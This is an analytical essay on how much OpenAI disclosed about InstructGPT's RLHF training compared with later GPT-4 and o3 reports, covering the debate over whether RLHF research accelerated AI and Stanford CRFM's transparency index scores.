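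The InstructGPT paper is more useful for deciding whether to adopt the method than for verifying its results. Developers could learn that the method worked on real customers' requests, that it took little computing power compared with pretraining, and which settings made training break down. Ouyang and colleagues were also frank about the models' failures. But readers who doubted the reported win rates could not check them.

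The policy does not explain everything OpenAI held back. The phrase "when it's safe to do so" allows exceptions, but OpenAI did not say whether it considered any part of InstructGPT unsafe to share. Releasing the demonstrations that labelers wrote for tasks they invented would have helped other developers align their models, which OpenAI said it wanted. OpenAI did not mention competition in the post as a reason for withholding anything, although it was selling access to its models at the time.

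### Whether the research gave too much away

Much of the argument that research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is harmful centered on Paul Christiano's 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, in which he defended his work on the method between 2017 and 2020. Christiano was the first author of a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, led OpenAI's early work on applying the method to language models, and co-authored the InstructGPT paper.

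He argued that researchers need to build the basic solution before they can study harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems help people judge other systems' work, also depend on learning from expensive human judgments. He thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because imitation learning (training on good examples, as in supervised fine-tuning) worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF anyway once it became profitable. He estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days, but he called this a wild guess, and he had an obvious interest in the answer.

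Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF could backfire, because people would underestimate what existing models could do, and progress would later come faster and more abruptly when they found out. Researchers call this hidden potential an overhang.

The AI safety company Conjecture replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that the field had too few leading researchers for anyone to assume that someone else would soon find a given idea. It also argued that small early advances have large later effects because progress is roughly exponential, and that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution as small, those contributions would add up.

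The point about exponential growth is weaker than it looks. Suppose AI capability, measured on some scale, doubles every year, and a discovery raises it by 5% today. The gap between capability with and without the discovery keeps widening, but every future milestone arrives only about 26 days early (log₂ 1.05 ≈ 0.07 years). The discovery would bring a distant milestone forward by much more than that only if it also raised the growth rate, for instance by attracting investment.

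Conjecture's most relevant argument for InstructGPT is that publishing a technique can speed up progress even if someone has already discovered it. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering. According to Conjecture, few people outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about this technique for a few years. Conjecture said that once it became widely known, companies began training models to reason this way, and the models' capabilities rose significantly.

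OpenAI had already published the basic method behind InstructGPT with its summarization work. The 2022 paper's main new findings were that the method worked across many kinds of request, and that labelers preferred a small model trained this way to one more than 100 times its size. Rivals could see the commercial value of that result without the training data. Publishing the exact settings probably helped them less, since the teams that later reproduced the pipeline chose very different ones.

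OpenAI hoped for this effect, writing in its August post that it wanted the work to inspire others in the industry to invest more in aligning language models. Conjecture would consider some of that investment harmful, because a model that follows instructions better is also a more useful product. Whether the paper did more good than harm therefore depends partly on how much of the new investment went into safety rather than into making models more powerful, which nobody measured.

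Oliver Habryka, commenting under Christiano's post, argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots. He thought supervised training would have made it much harder to stop a model from saying controversial things. Christiano thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. OpenAI's use of supervised fine-tuning for its main InstructGPT models on the API partly supports his view, though it doesn't show how well those models would have worked with millions of public users. Christiano also estimated that ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Those estimates concern the release of a product, so they provide little evidence about the effect of publishing a paper.

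Another critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that Christiano's work had made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done harm by making AI more capable if they would not have. Christiano answered that the main effect of most science is to make something happen sooner or differently. He added that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it also removes some of the reassurance that others would have developed RLHF anyway, since the harm from developing it sooner counts too.

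The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen raised a broader objection in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), calling practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" because it makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. He admired Christiano's essay but thought it only partly addressed this problem. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he added that armed forces, intelligence agencies and criminals can adapt the techniques that companies use to make their products acceptable.

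InstructGPT's pipeline is a clear example of a technique that works for any goal. The reward model learns whatever labelers prefer, so a group that paid labelers to rank the most effective propaganda first could use the same loss function and PPO settings. Withholding OpenAI's rankings would hardly hinder such a group, because it would want different ones. Nielsen therefore objects to developing and spreading the method at all, and a more selective paper would not have resolved his objection. As a remedy, he favors work on governance and on defenses outside the AI companies, not secrecy.

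It is also hard to tell in advance which research is too risky to publish. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* is a post about the dangers of publishing alignment work on current kinds of AI. Its writer later added a note endorsing it less strongly. They thought they had been too new to the field to judge how hazardous research might be, and that trying never to advance capabilities even slightly had held back their own progress. They still favored keeping research private if it blatantly advanced capabilities. This is one person's experience, but OpenAI faced the same problem in early 2022, when nobody knew how popular ChatGPT would be.

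Other safety researchers want companies to disclose more about RLHF. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post summarizing a 2023 paper on the method's weaknesses, argues that transparency would help the safety community understand RLHF and track progress on its problems. It also recommends that auditors consider details of the training process that could indicate risks. InstructGPT's training instructions would be one such detail, since they put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. OpenAI could show them to an auditor in confidence without giving them to competitors.

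### Whether anyone could check the results

Open-science researchers think that a scientific result should not depend on trusting the company that reports it, and that even a detailed description is no substitute for the data, code and model. Andreas Liesenfeld, Alianda Lopez and Mark Dingemanse applied this standard in *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), a survey of instruction-following models. They assessed how open each project was about its code, training data, model weights, RLHF data, licensing, documentation and means of access, and used ChatGPT as the closed point of comparison.

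The survey found that many projects calling themselves open source had inherited undocumented data, few shared their instruction-tuning data, and careful scientific documentation was very rare. It treats openness as a set of separate questions, which allows a fair description of a mixed case like InstructGPT. The InstructGPT paper documents the method in unusual detail, but the code, weights and human data remained private. The survey's results suggest that OpenAI was one of many developers that withheld their instruction data.

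If OpenAI had released the weights, outsiders could have tested the paper's models on their own prompts without seeing any customer's data. The API was a poor substitute because OpenAI had trained its main deployed models differently. The training code would have shown what OpenAI did where the paper omits details or contradicts itself.

Releasing weights carries a risk that releasing documentation does not, because a company can't take the weights back. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus. This is a serious argument against releasing the weights of a highly capable model, but it is less persuasive for InstructGPT, which was much weaker than later models and usually followed harmful instructions without any extra training.

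The open-science researchers have the stronger case on verification, because no one can confirm OpenAI's own results by reproducing the work with other data. But their standard leaves out customers' privacy and the acceleration that Conjecture fears, so it doesn't settle how much OpenAI should have released.

### How Stanford's index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), allows a more systematic comparison. It scores foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company built a model, what the model can do, and how the company distributes it. A model gets 1 point for each item its developer has disclosed well enough. CRFM publishes the criteria and a justification for each score.

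The criteria for a point are often modest. For data size, a company only has to report the total to one significant figure, such as 4 trillion tokens. Some indicators also accept an explanation of why the company is withholding the information. In the 2025 edition, for example, a company can earn the point for licensed data costs by stating that its contracts prohibit disclosing them.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the GPT-4 report in the May 2024 edition, has 26 indicators on data, labor and computing resources. GPT-4 earned four points on these:

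- how OpenAI curated its data
- how it filtered out harmful content
- what protections it gave data workers
- who owned the hardware (Microsoft Azure)

GPT-4 scored 0 on data size, data sources, instructions to workers, wages and compute. For many of the zeros, CRFM quotes the same sentence from the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI declines to give further details about the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI withheld far more than it had in the 2022 InstructGPT paper, but it gave two reasons, one of them commercial, whereas Ouyang and colleagues never explained why they withheld their data.

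A disclosure can earn a point without being detailed enough for an engineer to use. GPT-4 earned one for disclosing all the stages of its development because OpenAI had named pretraining, RLHF and further steering by other models. Ouyang and colleagues gave formulas, batch sizes and failed experiments for their stages. Someone trying to build a model would learn much more from their account, but the indicator is worth at most one point.

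Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *OpenAI Transparency Report* relies heavily on the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a document about the safety tests and risks of two models OpenAI released that April. OpenAI earned one point across the 29 indicators covering data, labor and computing resources, for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how websites can block it.

The scores of four out of 26 and one out of 29 exaggerate the decline because CRFM rewrote the questions between editions. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing worker protections alone. The 2025 edition combines protections, pay and location in one indicator, so a company that omits wages earns nothing for disclosing the other two. CRFM had also accepted a partial account of how OpenAI curated GPT-4's data, but in 2025 it required companies to describe every method, and OpenAI's mention of "rigorous filtering"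 did not qualify.

OpenAI lost a point on at least one question that was nearly unchanged from 2024 to 2025. It received the point in 2024 because the owner of GPT-4's hardware was known, but received none in 2025 on the question about its compute provider.

CRFM's 2025 scoring may also be a little harsh on OpenAI's disclosure of its instructions to workers. OpenAI got no point, though it had said it intended to use its public Model Spec as guidance for the people who train its models. CRFM wanted the instructions a company gave to each of its main sources of human data. The Model Spec describes how a model should behave, but it doesn't cover how a contractor should rank two flawed answers.

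### InstructGPT beside GPT-4 and later models

CRFM did not rate InstructGPT, and any score assigned later would depend on guesses about how its raters would treat partial answers. An item-by-item comparison of OpenAI's disclosures avoids this problem.

| Item | InstructGPT paper, 2022 | GPT-4, 2023 | o3 and o4-mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data size | Number of prompts in each of three training sets | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
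| Data sources | Number of prompts from labelers and from customers | Public and licensed data, with no breakdown | Public internet, partners, users, trainers and researchers, with no breakdown |
| Labeler instructions | Instructions for evaluations, but not for training data | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Wages | Not disclosed | "Market wage", with no amount | Not disclosed |
| Compute | Figures for two 175B models, but no hardware | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
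| Training settings | Most, but not the policy's final learning rate | Not disclosed | Not in the system card |

The 2022 paper is more informative than the GPT-4 report on five of the six items. The exception is wages. OpenAI has never given an amount, but the GPT-4 report at least states that workers receive a market wage. This is too vague to check, particularly if they are spread over several countries.

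The GPT-4 report discloses more than the InstructGPT paper on one matter outside the table, the protection of workers who handle disturbing material. According to the passage CRFM quotes, annotators could opt out of tasks they found unpleasant. Those working with sensitive content had mandatory breaks and could view images blurred or in grayscale, and vendors' workers received wellness surveys. The InstructGPT paper describes no comparable safeguards. OpenAI may have disclosed these protections in response to public criticism of how AI companies treat such workers.

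OpenAI's disclosure about customer data declined more clearly. The InstructGPT preprint named the product that the prompts came from, described the notice users saw, and gave the number of customer prompts at each stage. In the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI states only that some training data comes from its users. CRFM gave OpenAI no points for disclosing which products the data came from or how it notified their users. By then OpenAI's products had far more users than in 2021, so this information would have mattered to many more people.

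Some of the difference comes from the documents' purposes. Ouyang and colleagues wrote a research paper to persuade other scientists that a method works, and scientists expect sample sizes, settings and comparisons. OpenAI writes system cards mainly to tell users, policymakers and safety researchers how a finished model behaves and what risks it poses. A reader can learn a lot about a model's dangers from a good system card without learning how to train such a model.

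The documents also cover different amounts of work. Ouyang and colleagues described a fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3, whose pretraining OpenAI had already described in another paper. A full account of GPT-4 would also have had to cover pretraining, which costs much more than fine-tuning and whose details would help competitors more. The table's data and compute figures for InstructGPT leave out GPT-3's pretraining, whereas CRFM asks about everything that went into a model.

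OpenAI's brief ChatGPT announcement of November 2022 is a closer match for the later product reports. It gave no dataset sizes, wages, compute figures or learning rates, so OpenAI was already saying little about how it trained its products before GPT-4. But people curious about ChatGPT could at least turn to the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI published a technical report for GPT-4, but said in it that it would not disclose the details of how the model was trained.
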